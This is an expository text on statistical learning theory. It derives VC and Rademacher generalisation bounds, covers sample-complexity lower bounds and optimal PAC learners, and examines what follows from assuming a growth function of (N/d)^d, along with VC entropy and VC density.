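The $2N$ points are now fixed, and the class can label them in at most $\Pi(2N)$ ways. Functions with the same labelling make the same mistakes whichever way the coins fall, so one bad event per labelling is enough. The union bound gives $2\,\Pi(2N)e^{-N\varepsilon^2/8}$ for any fixed set of $2N$ points, and hence for random ones too. Multiplying by the 2 from the first step gives the VC inequality:

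$$P\big[\text{some } h\in H \text{ has a gap above } \varepsilon\big]\;\leq\;4\,\Pi(2N)\,e^{-N\varepsilon^2/8}.$$

The condition $N\geq2/\varepsilon^2$ can be dropped. For smaller $N$ the right-hand side is more than $4e^{-1/4}\approx3.1$, so the inequality holds trivially.

The exponent is 16 times smaller than in the finite-class bound. Halving $\varepsilon$ contributes a factor of 4, and the terms in step two contribute another 4 because they range from −1 to 1 rather than from 0 to 1. For the same count, the bound on the gap is therefore about four times as large. The count is $\Pi(2N)$ rather than $\Pi(N)$, which adds only about $d\ln2$ to its logarithm if $\Pi$ is a polynomial of degree $d$.

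The proof also assumes that its events have well-defined probabilities, an assumption most accounts put in a footnote. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, describe a case where it fails. Under the continuum hypothesis, the points of $[0,1]$ can be ordered so that each has only countably many predecessors. Let the class contain the function that always answers 0 and, for each point $x$, the function that answers 1 on everything after $x$. These sets are nested, so VCdim is 1. But if the true label is always 0 and points are drawn uniformly, the function that answers 1 after the last sample point (in this ordering) has a training error of 0 and a true error of 1. Classes that people use in practice don't behave like this. *Null Measurability at the Symmetrization Interface in VC Learning* (2026) examines the condition that symmetrisation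 needs, with computer-checked proofs in Lean.

### The realisable version

Blumer and colleagues simplify the ghost-sample proof for the realisable case, where the only event to rule out is that some function with true error above $\varepsilon$ gets every example in $S$ right.

A function with true error above $\varepsilon$ makes at least $\varepsilon N/2$ mistakes on the ghost sample $S'$ with probability greater than 1/2, provided $N\geq2/\varepsilon$. So we bound the probability that some labelling has $k\geq\varepsilon N/2$ mistakes among the $2N$ points, all of them in $S'$. Under random swaps within pairs, two mistakes in the same pair can't both land in $S'$. If no two mistakes share a pair, each lands in $S'$ independently with probability 1/2, so all $k$ do with probability $2^{-k}\leq2^{-\varepsilon N/2}$. A union bound over the labellings, with the factor of 2 from the first step,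 gives the bound $2\,\Pi(2N)\,2^{-\varepsilon N/2}$.

Setting this equal to $\delta$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every function with zero training error satisfies

$$\mathrm{err}(h)\;\leq\;\frac2N\Big(\log_2\Pi(2N)+\log_2\frac2\delta\Big).$$

Again the condition on $N$ costs nothing, because for $N<2/\varepsilon$ the bound on the probability exceeds 1.

### What the bounds give in numbers

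By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, $\Pi(2N)\leq(2eN/d)^d$ for a class with VCdim $d$, as long as $2N\geq d$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, every function in the class satisfies

$$|\mathrm{err}(h)-\widehat{\mathrm{err}}(h)|\;\leq\;\sqrt{\frac8N\Big(d\ln\frac{2eN}{d}+\ln\frac4\delta\Big)}.$$

For $d=10$, $N=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, the first term in the bracket is $10\ln(5{,}437)\approx86.0$ and the second is $\ln80\approx4.4$. The general bound is therefore $\sqrt{8\times90.4/10{,}000}\approx0.27$. In the realisable case, the same values give $(2/10{,}000)(124.1+5.3)\approx0.026$. The failure probability has little effect. Lowering $\delta$ to one in a million raises the general bound only from 0.27 to 0.28.

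A gap of 0.27 is a weak guarantee when the VC dimension $d$ is only 10 and the sample size $N$ is $1{,}000d$. For large $d$ the $\delta$ term is negligible, and the general bound drops below 1 when $N/d$ exceeds $8\ln(2eN/d)$, which happens at about $N=44d$. The bound drops below 1/2 at about $N=228d$ and below 0.1 at about $N=8{,}600d$. For $d=10$ the $\delta$ term is not negligible, and a bound below 1 requires 480 samples.

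Even so, counting labellings can give a far better bound than counting functions. Blumer and colleagues give the example of linear classifiers on strings of $n$ bits. This class is finite, with at least $2^{n(n-1)/2}$ functions, but its VCdim is at most $n+1$. For $n=1{,}000$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the finite-class bound for the realisable case requires at least 3.4 million samples, while the version with $\Pi(2N)$ requires about 200,000.

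An argument specific to one class and learner can give an even better bound. Another example in the same paper is learning what counts as a "medium build" from height and weight, where the true rule is a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. The learner outputs the smallest such rectangle that contains all the positive examples, which always lies inside the true one. The argument uses four strips, one along each inner edge of the true rectangle, each with probability $\varepsilon/4$. If every strip contains a sample point, the error is at most $\varepsilon$. This happens with probability at least $1-4e^{-\varepsilon N/4}$, so $(4/\varepsilon)\ln(4/\delta)$ samples are enough, or 176 for $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$. These rectangles have VCdim 4, for which the general realisable bound gives about 930. However, the VC bound applies to any learner that fits the sample, including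 one that chooses the largest rectangle consistent with it.

Blumer and colleagues derive an intermediate bound, for functions with low but nonzero training error, from a theorem of Vapnik. Except with probability $8\,\Pi(2N)e^{-\varepsilon N/16}$, every function with training error at most $\varepsilon/2$ has true error at most $\varepsilon$. In the running example, a training error of 7.3% then guarantees a true error of at most 14.6%, while the general bound guarantees only that it is at most 34%.

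### A shorter route through Rademacher complexity

Much of the factor of 16 in the exponent comes from the method of proof. Courses today often derive the bound differently, as does van Erven (2026), in *Machine Learning Theory 2026 Lecture 5*. Let $Z$ be the largest value of $\mathrm{err}(h)-\widehat{\mathrm{err}}(h)$ over the class. Replacing one sample point changes every training error by at most $1/N$, so it changes $Z$ by at most $1/N$. McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's from averages to any function with this property, implies that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

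$$Z\;\leq\;E[Z]+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

So it remains to bound an average, and the chance of failure no longer enters. (Wu (2019), in *Fundamental Theorem of Statistical Learning*, uses the cruder Markov inequality at this point, which is simpler but multiplies the bound by $1/\delta$, or 20 in the running example.)

The ghost sample and the random swaps then do the same work as before. The true error of $h$ is the expected value of its error rate on $S'$, so $E[Z]$ is at most the expected largest difference between the two error rates. The swaps attach random signs to the $N$ differences. The maximum of a sum is at most the sum of the maxima, which separates $S$ from $S'$ and leaves two identical terms:

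$$E[Z]\;\leq\;2\,E\Big[\max_{h\in H}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\sigma_i\,\ell_i(h)\Big],$$

where $\ell_i(h)$ is 1 if $h$ gets the $i$th point of $S$ wrong and 0 otherwise. The expectation on the right, without the 2, is the Rademacher complexity of the class's mistakes. It measures how well the class can match its mistakes to random signs. For a single function it is 0. A class that shatters the sample can err exactly where the sign is positive, which gives 1/2 and makes the bound 1.

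To bring in the growth function, one needs a result that Mohri, in *Learning with Infinite Hypothesis Sets*, credits to Massart (2000). Let $A$ be a finite set of vectors, each of length at most $R$. Then

$$E\Big[\max_{a\in A}\sum_i\sigma_i a_i\Big]\;\leq\;R\sqrt{2\ln|A|}.$$

The proof of Massart's lemma takes a few lines. Write $M$ for the maximum. For any $t>0$,

$$e^{tE[M]}\;\leq\;E\big[e^{tM}\big]\;\leq\;\sum_{a\in A}E\big[e^{t\sum_i\sigma_i a_i}\big]\;\leq\;|A|\,e^{t^2R^2/2}.$$

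The first step is Jensen's inequality. The second replaces the largest term by the sum of all the terms, which is a form of the union bound. The third holds because the average of $e^{x}$ and $e^{-x}$ is at most $e^{x^2/2}$. Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ gives $E[M]\leq\ln|A|/t+tR^2/2$, and $t=\sqrt{2\ln|A|}/R$ minimises the right-hand side.

On a given sample there are at most $\Pi(N)$ different vectors of mistakes. Subtracting 1/2 from every entry doesn't change the expected maximum, since the signs average to zero, and it makes each vector's length exactly $\sqrt N/2$. The lemma then gives $E[Z]\leq\sqrt{2\ln\Pi(N)/N}$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, every function satisfies

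$$\mathrm{err}(h)\;\leq\;\widehat{\mathrm{err}}(h)+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln\Pi(N)}{N}}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

This bound replaces the $\Pi(2N)$ in the VC inequality with $\Pi(N)$, and the 8 with a 2. For large $d$, it drops below 1 near $N=5.4d$, compared with $44d$ for the VC inequality. The table compares the bounds for $d=10$ and $\delta=0.05$, using the Sauer–Shelah bound for $\Pi$.

| $N$ | VC inequality | Rademacher route | Realisable case |
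|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.9 | 0.94 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| 10,000 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.026 |
| 100,000 | 0.095 | 0.049 | 0.0033 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.033 | 0.017 | 0.00039 |

Rademacher complexity also depends on the actual sample, so it can be much smaller than the worst case over all samples. Mohri warns that computing it requires solving ERM problems with random labels, which is usually hard.

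Work on the constants continues. *A Refinement of Vapnik–Chervonenkis' Theorem* (2026) replaces Hoeffding's inequality with a normal approximation, which brings in a factor of about $1/(\varepsilon\sqrt N)$. In the running example, where $\varepsilon\sqrt N$ is 27, this factor would reduce a logarithm of 90 by only about 3.

### How many samples any learner needs

The upper bounds show that a finite VCdim is enough for learning. It is also necessary if the guarantee has to hold for every distribution. Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues, in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*, prove that for $d\geq2$, $\varepsilon\leq1/8$ and $\delta\leq1/100$, every learner needs at least

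$$\frac{d-1}{32\,\varepsilon}$$

samples, even in the realisable case. This applies to learners with unlimited computing power, and to learners that may output functions from outside the class.

The proof constructs a hard distribution on $d$ points that the class shatters. One point has probability $1-8\varepsilon$, and the other $d-1$ share the remaining $8\varepsilon$ equally. A sample of size $(d-1)/(32\varepsilon)$ contains on average $(d-1)/4$ draws of these rare points, and with probability at least 0.08 it misses at least half of them. Coin tosses determine the true labels of the rare points. Because the class shatters the points, each outcome matches some function in the class, so the realisable assumption holds. The learner can only guess the labels of points it has not seen, so on average it gets at least a quarter of the rare points wrong, and its expected error is at least $2\varepsilon$.

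If the learner gets the common point right, the error can't exceed $8\varepsilon$, so an average of $2\varepsilon$ means it exceeds $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1/7$. The overall probability of failure is therefore at least $0.08/7$, which is above $1/100$. This is an average over random labels, so at least one fixed labelling has a failure probability at least this high.

Blumer and colleagues add a lower bound on the sample size of $\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac1\delta$, which comes from the chance that the sample never includes a particular point of probability $\varepsilon$. Without the realisable assumption, the required sample size grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$. Mohri quotes a result from Anthony and Bartlett (1999) that for every learner there is a distribution on which, with probability at least 1/64, the learner's error exceeds that of the best function in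 the class by more than $\sqrt{d/(320N)}$.

If VCdim is infinite, these lower bounds exceed any sample size one might name, so no learner has a guarantee for the sine-wave classifiers that holds for all distributions. Wu states the full equivalence, often called the fundamental theorem of statistical learning. For a class of binary classifiers (and setting aside measurability), the following conditions are all equivalent:

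- VCdim is finite.
- The class has the uniform convergence property.
- ERM comes close to the best function in the class, with high probability, given enough samples.
- Some learner does so, which is what it means for a class to be PAC learnable ("probably approximately correct").

The sample size in these conditions may depend on $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ but not on the distribution or on which function is correct. If that requirement is relaxed, a class with infinite VCdim can be learnable. Blumer and colleagues give the example of all finite unions of intervals, which a practical algorithm learns if the sample size may grow with the number of intervals in the correct union. Unions of at most $s$ intervals have VCdim $2s$, so learning a union of few intervals takes few samples.

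In the running example, the lower bound on the error in the realisable case is $9/320{,}000$, or about 0.00003, while the upper bound is 0.026. The logarithm $\log_2(2eN/d)$ accounts for a factor of only 12 between them. The rest comes from constants, which Ehrenfeucht and colleagues made no serious attempt to optimise.

### The remaining logarithm

In the realisable case, the upper bound on the sample size grows like $(d/\varepsilon)\log(1/\varepsilon)$ and the lower bound like $d/\varepsilon$. Some versions of ERM do need the extra logarithm. Suppose the class is again the functions that equal 1 on at most $d$ points, the domain now has $d/\varepsilon$ equally likely points, and the true function is always 0. A worst-case version of ERM could choose a function that equals 1 on $d$ points outside the sample. This function has training error 0 and true error $\varepsilon$, and such a choice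 remains possible until fewer than $d$ points are unseen, which takes about $(d/\varepsilon)\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ samples. With $d=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the domain has 1,000 points and this takes about 4,600 samples.

A better choice of function would solve this problem, but not every problem. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) reports that the logarithm is unavoidable in general for proper learners, which must output a function from the class. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) shows that it disappears for certain learning rules in some cases. It also disappears when $\ln|H|$ is proportional to VCdim, because the finite-class bound then matches the lower bound up to a constant. An example from Ehrenfeucht and colleagues is the class of conjunctions of $n$ yes-or-no variables or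 their negations, which has about $3^n$ functions and a VCdim of at least $n$.

Improper learners can avoid the logarithm for every class of finite VCdim. Whether they could was, in the words of *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning* (2024), "a major open problem for decades". The solution is to let several classifiers vote. Simon (2015) considered two classifiers, the second of which fits data that are independent of the first. Suppose the first errs on a region of probability $p$. About $pN$ of the second classifier's training points fall in that region, and it gets all of them right. So by the ordinary bound, its error rate within the region is roughly $\frac{d}{pN}\log\frac{pN}{d}$. The chance that both err on a new point is $p$ times this, or

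$$\frac dN\log\frac{pN}{d}.$$

Since $p$ is only about $\frac dN\log\frac Nd$, the logarithm becomes the logarithm of a logarithm. Simon repeated the argument with more classifiers, leaving a factor that grows very slowly.

Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, removed that factor too, with a recursive scheme. It sets aside three blocks of data and makes three recursive calls, each of which trains its classifiers on two of the blocks and on parts of the remaining data. The vote from each call is thus independent of one block that all the classifiers in the other two calls have fitted, which is what Simon's argument needs. If the vote in each smaller problem has an error of at most $c\,(d+\log(1/\delta))/N$, the argument turns the constant $c$ into something that grows only like $\log c$. For a large enough $c$ this is no more than $c$, so the bound survives every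 level of the recursion. Hanneke's learner therefore needs only

$$O\Big(\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\Big)$$

samples, which matches the lower bounds up to a constant.

Later work simplified the learner. *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions* (2026) compares the number of voters in Hanneke's scheme with the number in bagging, an older practical method that trains each voter on a random resample of the data. Hanneke's scheme uses $N^{\log_4 3}$ voters, or nearly 1,500 for 10,000 samples. Larsen proved in 2023 that bagging needs a number proportional to $\log(N/\delta)$.

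*Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (Rawal and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) shows that a majority vote of three classifiers reaches the optimal rate. Each classifier is trained on a different third of the sample and can be any that fits that third. The vote is wrong only where at least two of the three are wrong, so the proof bounds the overlap between their errors. *The optimal information complexity of VC learning* (2026) reaches the optimal rate differently, using a randomised vote of five. Its central quantity measures how much a learner's mistakes on $2N$ points reveal about which $N$ of them it trained on, so the argument still uses the ghost sample in another form.

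None of this yet improves the bounds at realistic sample sizes. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy prove an error bound of $10^7(d+\ln(1/\delta))/N$, which is vacuous until $N$ exceeds ten million times $d$. It beats the ordinary bound for ERM only when $2\log_2(2eN/d)$ exceeds $10^7$, by which point $N/d$ has about 1.5 million digits. The constant is a by-product of a short proof, so the learner may do much better than its guarantee.

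Without the realisability assumption, ERM itself achieves the optimal rate of $(d+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$. Ben-David and colleagues credit this to Talagrand's use of chaining, a method that applies the union bound at many scales at once. They also show that noisy labels are not the only cause of the $1/\varepsilon^2$ dependence. When the labels follow a fixed rule outside the class, the required sample size still grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ if functions in the class can differ on arbitrarily many points, as linear classifiers can. It drops to roughly $1/\varepsilon$ if any two functions in the class differ on only a limited number of points.

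The bound without the logarithm again has a large constant. *Improving Generalization Bounds for VC Classes Using the Hypergeometric Tail Inversion* (2021) compares a standard chaining bound with one of Vapnik's that keeps the logarithm, and finds that the chaining bound is tighter only when $N$ exceeds about $10^{335}d$. The logarithm has to reach about 770 to outweigh the constant in the chaining bound.

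## What follows from assuming the count is (N/d)^d

The error bounds depend on the class only through the logarithm of its growth function, so assuming a formula for $\Pi(N)$ immediately gives a bound. One such formula is $(N/d)^d$, which resembles the Sauer–Shelah bound $(eN/d)^d$ with a seemingly minor constant omitted. Here $d$ is the exponent in the assumed formula and need not equal the VCdim of the class.

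### The scaling it gives

With $\ln\Pi(N)=d\ln(N/d)$, the main term of the Rademacher bound on the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2d\ln(N/d)}{N}},$$

and the main term of the realisable bound, which uses the count on $2N$ points, is

$$\frac{2d}{N}\log_2\frac{2N}{d}.$$

The terms with $\delta$ are negligible when $d$ is large. The rest of the bound depends only on the ratio $N/d$, so a class with ten times the $d$ needs ten times the data for the same guarantee. Restoring the $e$, which makes the count $(eN/d)^d$, adds exactly $d$ to $\ln\Pi(N)$.

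| $N/d$ | General, without $e$ | General, with $e$ | Realisable, without $e$ | Realisable, with $e$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 2.0 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 1.18 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 1.15 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.118 | 0.126 | 0.022 | 0.025 |
| 10,000 | 0.043 | 0.045 | 0.0029 | 0.0031 |

When $N/d$ is large, the factor of $e$ hardly matters. Reaching a gap of 0.1 takes about 1,460 samples per unit of $d$ without it and about 1,690 with it.

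The $e$ changes the failure probability far more than it changes the number of samples needed. *Online Learning of Neural Networks* (2025) states the uniform convergence theorem with $(eN/d)^d$ in the failure probability, multiplied by $e^{-N\varepsilon^2/32}$. Leaving out the $e$ divides the probability by $e^d$, which is about $10^{434}$ for $d=1{,}000$. An extra $32d/\varepsilon^2$ samples offset this factor, and the theorem already needs about $\ln(N/d)$ times that many.

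*The Optimal Sample Complexity of Pointwise Replicable Agnostic Learning* (2026) explains how chaining removes the logarithm in the general case. The count $\Pi(N)$ treats two labellings as distinct even if they differ on only one point in a million. Haussler proved that if the VC dimension is $d$, a set of labellings that all differ from one another on at least a fraction $q$ of the sample has at most $(c/q)^d$ members, for some constant $c$ and however large $N$ is. Chaining approximates each function by a coarse representative, then by successively finer ones. The $k$th refinement adds at most a constant times $2^{-k}\sqrt{d(k+1)/N}$ to the expected gap, and the sum over all $k$ is a constant times $\sqrt{d/N}$. The worst gap therefore grows like $\sqrt{d/N}$, not the $\sqrt{d\ln(N/d)/N}$ that the simple proof gives.

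In the realisable case some versions of ERM need the logarithm for some classes, but for others it stops growing as $N$ increases. *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization* (2024) uses a bound in which the logarithm contains $s/d$ instead of $N/d$. Here $s$ is the star number, the largest number of points such that, for each point, some function in the class disagrees with the true function at that point and agrees with it at all the others. For thresholds on a line $s$ is at most 2, because moving the threshold can flip a single point only if that point is the nearest on its side. With $\delta=0.05$ the bound for thresholds is then about $352/N$. Its constants are so large, though, that the ordinary bound with the exact count $2N+1$ is better until $N$ reaches about $10^{51}$.

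### One labelling at N = d

At $N=d$ the assumed count is 1. If two functions in a class differ at some point, any $d$ points that include it have at least two labellings. So a class that satisfied $\Pi(N)\leq(N/d)^d$ for every $N\geq d$ would contain only one function.

The general bound in the table has the same problem. Without the $e$, it is 0 at $N=d$ and rises to 0.86 at $N=ed$ before falling. The bound is false for some classes, although it never exceeds 1 and so appears informative at every sample size. One example is the class of functions that output 1 on at most $d$ points, when every true label is 1 and no single input has positive probability. A function that outputs 1 on $d$ of the sample points and 0 everywhere else has a true error of 1 and a training error of $1-d/N$, so its gap is $d/N$. At $N=1.2d$ the gap is 0.83, but the formula gives a bound of 0.55.

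The formula $(N/d)^d$ is a lower bound on the Sauer–Shelah maximum, because that maximum is a sum that includes $\binom Nd$, the product of the fractions $\frac{N-i}{d-i}$ for $i=0,\dots,d-1$, each of which is at least $N/d$. The class of functions that equal 1 on at most $d$ points reaches the maximum, so its count exceeds $(N/d)^d$ at every $N\geq d$.

Other classes satisfy the formula once $N$ is large enough. A class with VCdim $d$ has at least $2^d$ labellings whenever $N\geq d$, so the formula is too small for every such class until $N=2d$. A class whose functions are arbitrary on $d$ fixed points and 0 elsewhere has exactly $2^d$ labellings from $N=d$ onwards, so it satisfies the formula from $N=2d$. Lines in the plane have a VCdim of 3 and a growth function of $N^2-N+2$, which is at most $(N/3)^3$ from $N=27$ onwards.

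For $N<d$, the formula gives less than one labelling, which is impossible for any nonempty class, and its logarithm is negative. For fixed $N$, $(N/d)^d$ increases with $d$ only up to $d=N/e$ and then decreases. Raising $d$ past that point to represent a larger model therefore gives a smaller count and a tighter bound, even while $N>d$.

Even $(eN/d)^d$ does not hold for every $N$. MLweb's *Sauer's Lemma* states it only for $N>d$, and below about $N=0.53d$ it is smaller than $2^N$, even though the class shatters some sets of that size. The VC inequality uses the count on $2N$ points, so MLweb's *My first VC bound based on the VC-dimension* requires $N>d/2$.

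### What the missing factor is worth

A sharper estimate of the Sauer–Shelah sum shows how large the correction to $d\ln(N/d)$ is. For $d\leq N/2$ the sum is at most $2^{N h(d/N)}$, where

$$h(p)=p\log_2\frac1p+(1-p)\log_2\frac1{1-p}$$

is the binary entropy. The natural logarithm of this estimate is

$$d\ln\frac Nd+(N-d)\ln\frac{N}{N-d}.$$

The first term is the assumed formula, and the second is a correction that is $0.69d$ at $N=2d$ and approaches $d$ as $N$ grows. The sum is at least $1/(N+1)$ times the estimate, so a better proof could not remove the correction for classes that reach the Sauer–Shelah maximum.

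The formulas also differ in the sample size $N$ at which they first fall below $2^N$, the number of possible labellings. For $d=100$, the Sauer–Shelah sum is one less than $2^N$ at $N=101$ and exactly half of it at $N=201$. The entropy estimate drops below $2^N$ just after $N=200$. The bound $(eN/d)^d$ does so only at about $N=305$, where the Sauer–Shelah sum is already down to about $2^{275}$. The formula without the $e$ is never above $2^{0.54N}$, so it rules out most labellings even where the class can produce all of them.

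Assuming the count is $(N/d)^d$ changes the results of proofs that use $N$ close to $d$. *Some model-theoretic consequences of high-arity uniform convergence, part I* (2026) considers the functions that equal 1 exactly where two members of a class disagree. Two labellings from the original class determine each labelling of the new one, so the new class can shatter $m$ points only if $2^m\leq\Pi(m)^2$. The entropy estimate then gives $m\leq9.09d$, where $d$ is the VC dimension of the original class. The bound $(em/d)^d$ gives about $9.34d$, while $(m/d)^d$ would give $4d$, less than half the proved value.

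### A constant inside the bracket

Growth bounds for particular classes often have the form $(cN/k)^k$, where $k$ is something like the number of parameters and $c$ depends on other features of the class, such as the degree of the polynomials that define it. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) bound the growth function of a neural network by a product of such factors, one for each layer, in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*.

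A bound of this form also limits VCdim. If the class shatters $n$ points, then $2^n\leq(cn/k)^k$, so

$$n\leq k\log_2\frac{cn}{k}.$$

The unknown $n$ is on both sides, but only inside a logarithm on the right. Filmus, Moran and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability*, separate two cases, for $c\geq2$. If $n/k\leq c$, the right-hand side is at most $k\log_2c^2=2k\log_2c$. If $n/k>c$, it is less than $2k\log_2(n/k)$, which is possible only if $n<4k$. Either way,

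$$\mathrm{VCdim}\leq4k\log_2c.$$

Solving the inequality numerically gives smaller upper bounds on VCdim, about $3.05k$ for $c=e$, $13.7k$ for $c=1{,}000$ and $24.6k$ for $c=10^6$. Raising $c$ from $1{,}000$ to $10^6$ adds only about $11k$ to the VCdim bound. The error bound also grows slowly with $c$, since the logarithm of the count is $k\ln(N/k)+k\ln c$.

The simple bound $N^d$ is the case $k=c=d$. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) uses it to bound how many mistakes a learner makes when it can choose the order of the examples. It is a valid upper bound on the count when the VCdim is at least 2 and there are at least two points. Thresholds, which have a VCdim of 1, exceed it by one labelling. For large $d$, $N^d$ is much looser than $(eN/d)^d$. When $d$ is a million and $N$ is a billion, the logarithm of the bound is $20.7d$ for $N^d$ and $7.9d$ for $(eN/d)^d$.

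The constant $c$ in a bound of the form $(cN/k)^k$ can be arbitrarily large. For example, a class of $2^M$ functions satisfies the bound with $k=1$ and $c=2^M$. The exponent is then only 1, but the logarithm of the bound is $M\ln2+\ln N$, and for large $M$ and any realistic $N$, almost all of that comes from $c$.

Filmus and colleagues have a less artificial example. They study strategic classification, where people change their features to get a favourable decision, as when applicants retake an exam because a university weighs the score. Suppose that the classifier has $k$ parameters and $l$ input features, and that polynomial conditions of total complexity $D$ define both the classifier and the changes people can make. In the realisable case the number of samples that ERM needs is then of order

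$$\frac{k\log(1/\varepsilon)+k^2l\log D+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

As $\varepsilon$ goes to 0, the first term dominates, so the exponent $k$ determines the rate. But ignoring the unstated constants, the first term exceeds the second only when $\varepsilon<D^{-kl}$, which for $k=3$, $l=2$ and $D=10$ means an error rate below one in a million. When the conditions may also contain exponentials, the most general theorem in the paper replaces the second term with a constant. This constant is unspecified because the proof relies on a non-constructive result from logic. Filmus and colleagues point out that it matters at any fixed $\varepsilon$.

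### Other assumed growth rates

The direct bound on the gap goes to zero whenever $\ln\Pi(N)/N$ does, so the count doesn't have to be polynomial. The table gives $\sqrt{2\ln\Pi(N)/N}$ for several assumed counts.

| Assumed count | $N=10{,}000$ | $N=1{,}000{,}000$ | As $N$ grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(eN/100)^{100}$ | 0.33 | 0.045 | goes to 0 |
| $2^{\sqrt N}$ | 0.12 | 0.037 | goes to 0 |
| $2^{N^{0.9}}$ | 0.74 | 0.59 | goes to 0 slowly |
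| $(eN/d)^d$ with $d=\sqrt N$ | 0.33 | 0.13 | goes to 0 |
| $(eN/d)^d$ with $d=N/20$ | 0.63 | 0.63 | constant |
| $1.1^N$ | 0.44 | 0.44 | constant |
| $2^N$ | 1.18 | 1.18 | constant |

If the count is $2^{N^\alpha}$ with $\alpha<1$, the bound shrinks like $N^{-(1-\alpha)/2}$. If the count is $(N/d)^d$ and $d$ grows with $N$, the bound goes to zero exactly when $N/d$ goes to infinity. The convergence can be very slow. With $d=N/\ln N$, for example, the bound is still 0.72 at a million samples.

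For one fixed class, though, the Sauer–Shelah dichotomy rules out several rows of the table, so a bound assumed for every $N$ can force a much smaller count than the bound itself. If $\Pi(N)\leq2^{\sqrt N}$ for every $N$, two points have at most $2^{1.41}\approx2.7$ labellings, and therefore at most 2. VCdim is then at most 1 and the count at most $N+1$. The same is true of the bound $2^{N^\alpha}$ for any $\alpha<1$, because $2^{2^\alpha}$ is less than 4. If $\Pi(N)\leq1.1^N$ for every $N$, a single point has only one labelling, so the class contains one function.

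A constant in front makes such assumptions less extreme but doesn't change the conclusion. Suppose $\Pi(N)\leq1000\times1.9^N$ for every $N$. Then a class that shatters $n$ points must satisfy $2^n\leq1000\times1.9^n$, so $n$ is at most 134. The direct bound is useless here, but by the Sauer–Shelah lemma the count is polynomial, so the gap goes to zero for every distribution. For a fixed class, any assumed bound that is below $2^N$ at even one value of $N$ is enough to give this result.

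The rows where $d$ grows with $N$ make sense if the class changes with the sample size, for example if someone trains larger networks on larger datasets. Each $N$ then has its own class and its own bound, and the dichotomy doesn't relate the classes to one another. If the ratio $N/d$ stays constant, the bound stays constant as $N$ grows.

### The average over the actual distribution

The growth function describes the worst sample of each size, and the VC bounds built on it hold for every distribution and every true function. *VC Theory Overview*, a forum post, argues that this is why the bounds require so much data for neural networks, because they have to cover targets that a network can represent but that never come up in practice. One can instead assume that the count is (N/d)^d for samples from the actual distribution.

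The relevant quantity is then the VC entropy $H(N)$, the expected value of $\log_2$ of the number of labellings of a random sample of size $N$. The number of labellings of two samples combined is at most the product of their separate counts, so $H(N+M)\leq H(N)+H(M)$. Vapnik and Chervonenkis use this to show that $H(N)/N$ converges to a limit between 0 and 1, and that for large $N$ the $\log_2$ of the count on a random sample, divided by $N$, is close to that limit with high probability. Their condition for uniform convergence is that this limit is 0.

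*An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory* (Vapnik, 1999) places the annealed entropy between the VC entropy and the growth function. The annealed entropy is the logarithm of the expected count, whereas the VC entropy is the expected logarithm of the count. If the annealed entropy divided by $N$ goes to 0, the probability of a large gap falls exponentially with $N$. The same condition on the VC entropy guarantees convergence but gives no rate. Convergence holds under every distribution if and only if $\ln\Pi(N)/N$ goes to 0.

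On average, the number of labellings can grow at a rate between polynomial and exponential, which is impossible in the worst case. Suppose the inputs are positive integers, the integer $j$ has probability proportional to $1/j^2$, and the class contains every function on the integers. Its VCdim is infinite and $\Pi(N)=2^N$. But a random sample contains many repeats, and a sample with $k$ distinct integers has only $2^k$ labellings. The expected number of distinct integers is about $1.38\sqrt N$, so $H(N)$ grows like $\sqrt N$. The Rademacher bound for this distribution is then about 0.14 at 10,000 samples and 0.044 at a million, while bounds from the growth function are vacuous at every sample size.

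If $H(N)$ grows in proportion to $N$, the gap does not go to zero. Suppose inputs are continuous and fall in some region $A$ with probability 0.1, and the functions are arbitrary on $A$ and 0 elsewhere. A typical sample then has about $2^{0.1N}$ labellings. If the true label is always 0, a function that equals 0 on the sample and 1 on the rest of $A$ has a training error of 0 and a true error of 0.1 at every sample size. *Uniform Approximation of Vapnik-Chervonenkis Classes* (2010) cites a theorem of Talagrand that, when no single point has positive probability, uniform convergence fails only if, as in this example, the class shatters all the sample points in some region of positive probability, however many there are.

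Taking the average does not repair $(N/d)^d$ at small $N$. If $H(N)=d\log_2(N/d)$, then $H(d)=0$, and so $H(2d)\leq2H(d)=0$. But the formula gives $H(2d)=d$.

### Large samples only: VC density

One can also drop the small values of $N$ and make an assumption only about the eventual rate of growth. The VC density of a class is the smallest exponent that works for large samples, or more exactly

$$\limsup_{N\to\infty}\frac{\ln\Pi(N)}{\ln N}.$$

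The VC density is never greater than VCdim, by the Sauer–Shelah lemma. *Vapnik-Chervonenkis density in some theories without the independence property, I* (Aschenbrenner, Dolich and colleagues, 2011) gives examples where the two are equal and where they differ. For unions of $k$ intervals on a line, both are $2k$. For half-spaces, the density is one less than VCdim, by Cover's count. The density need not be a whole number, but no class has a density strictly between 0 and 1.

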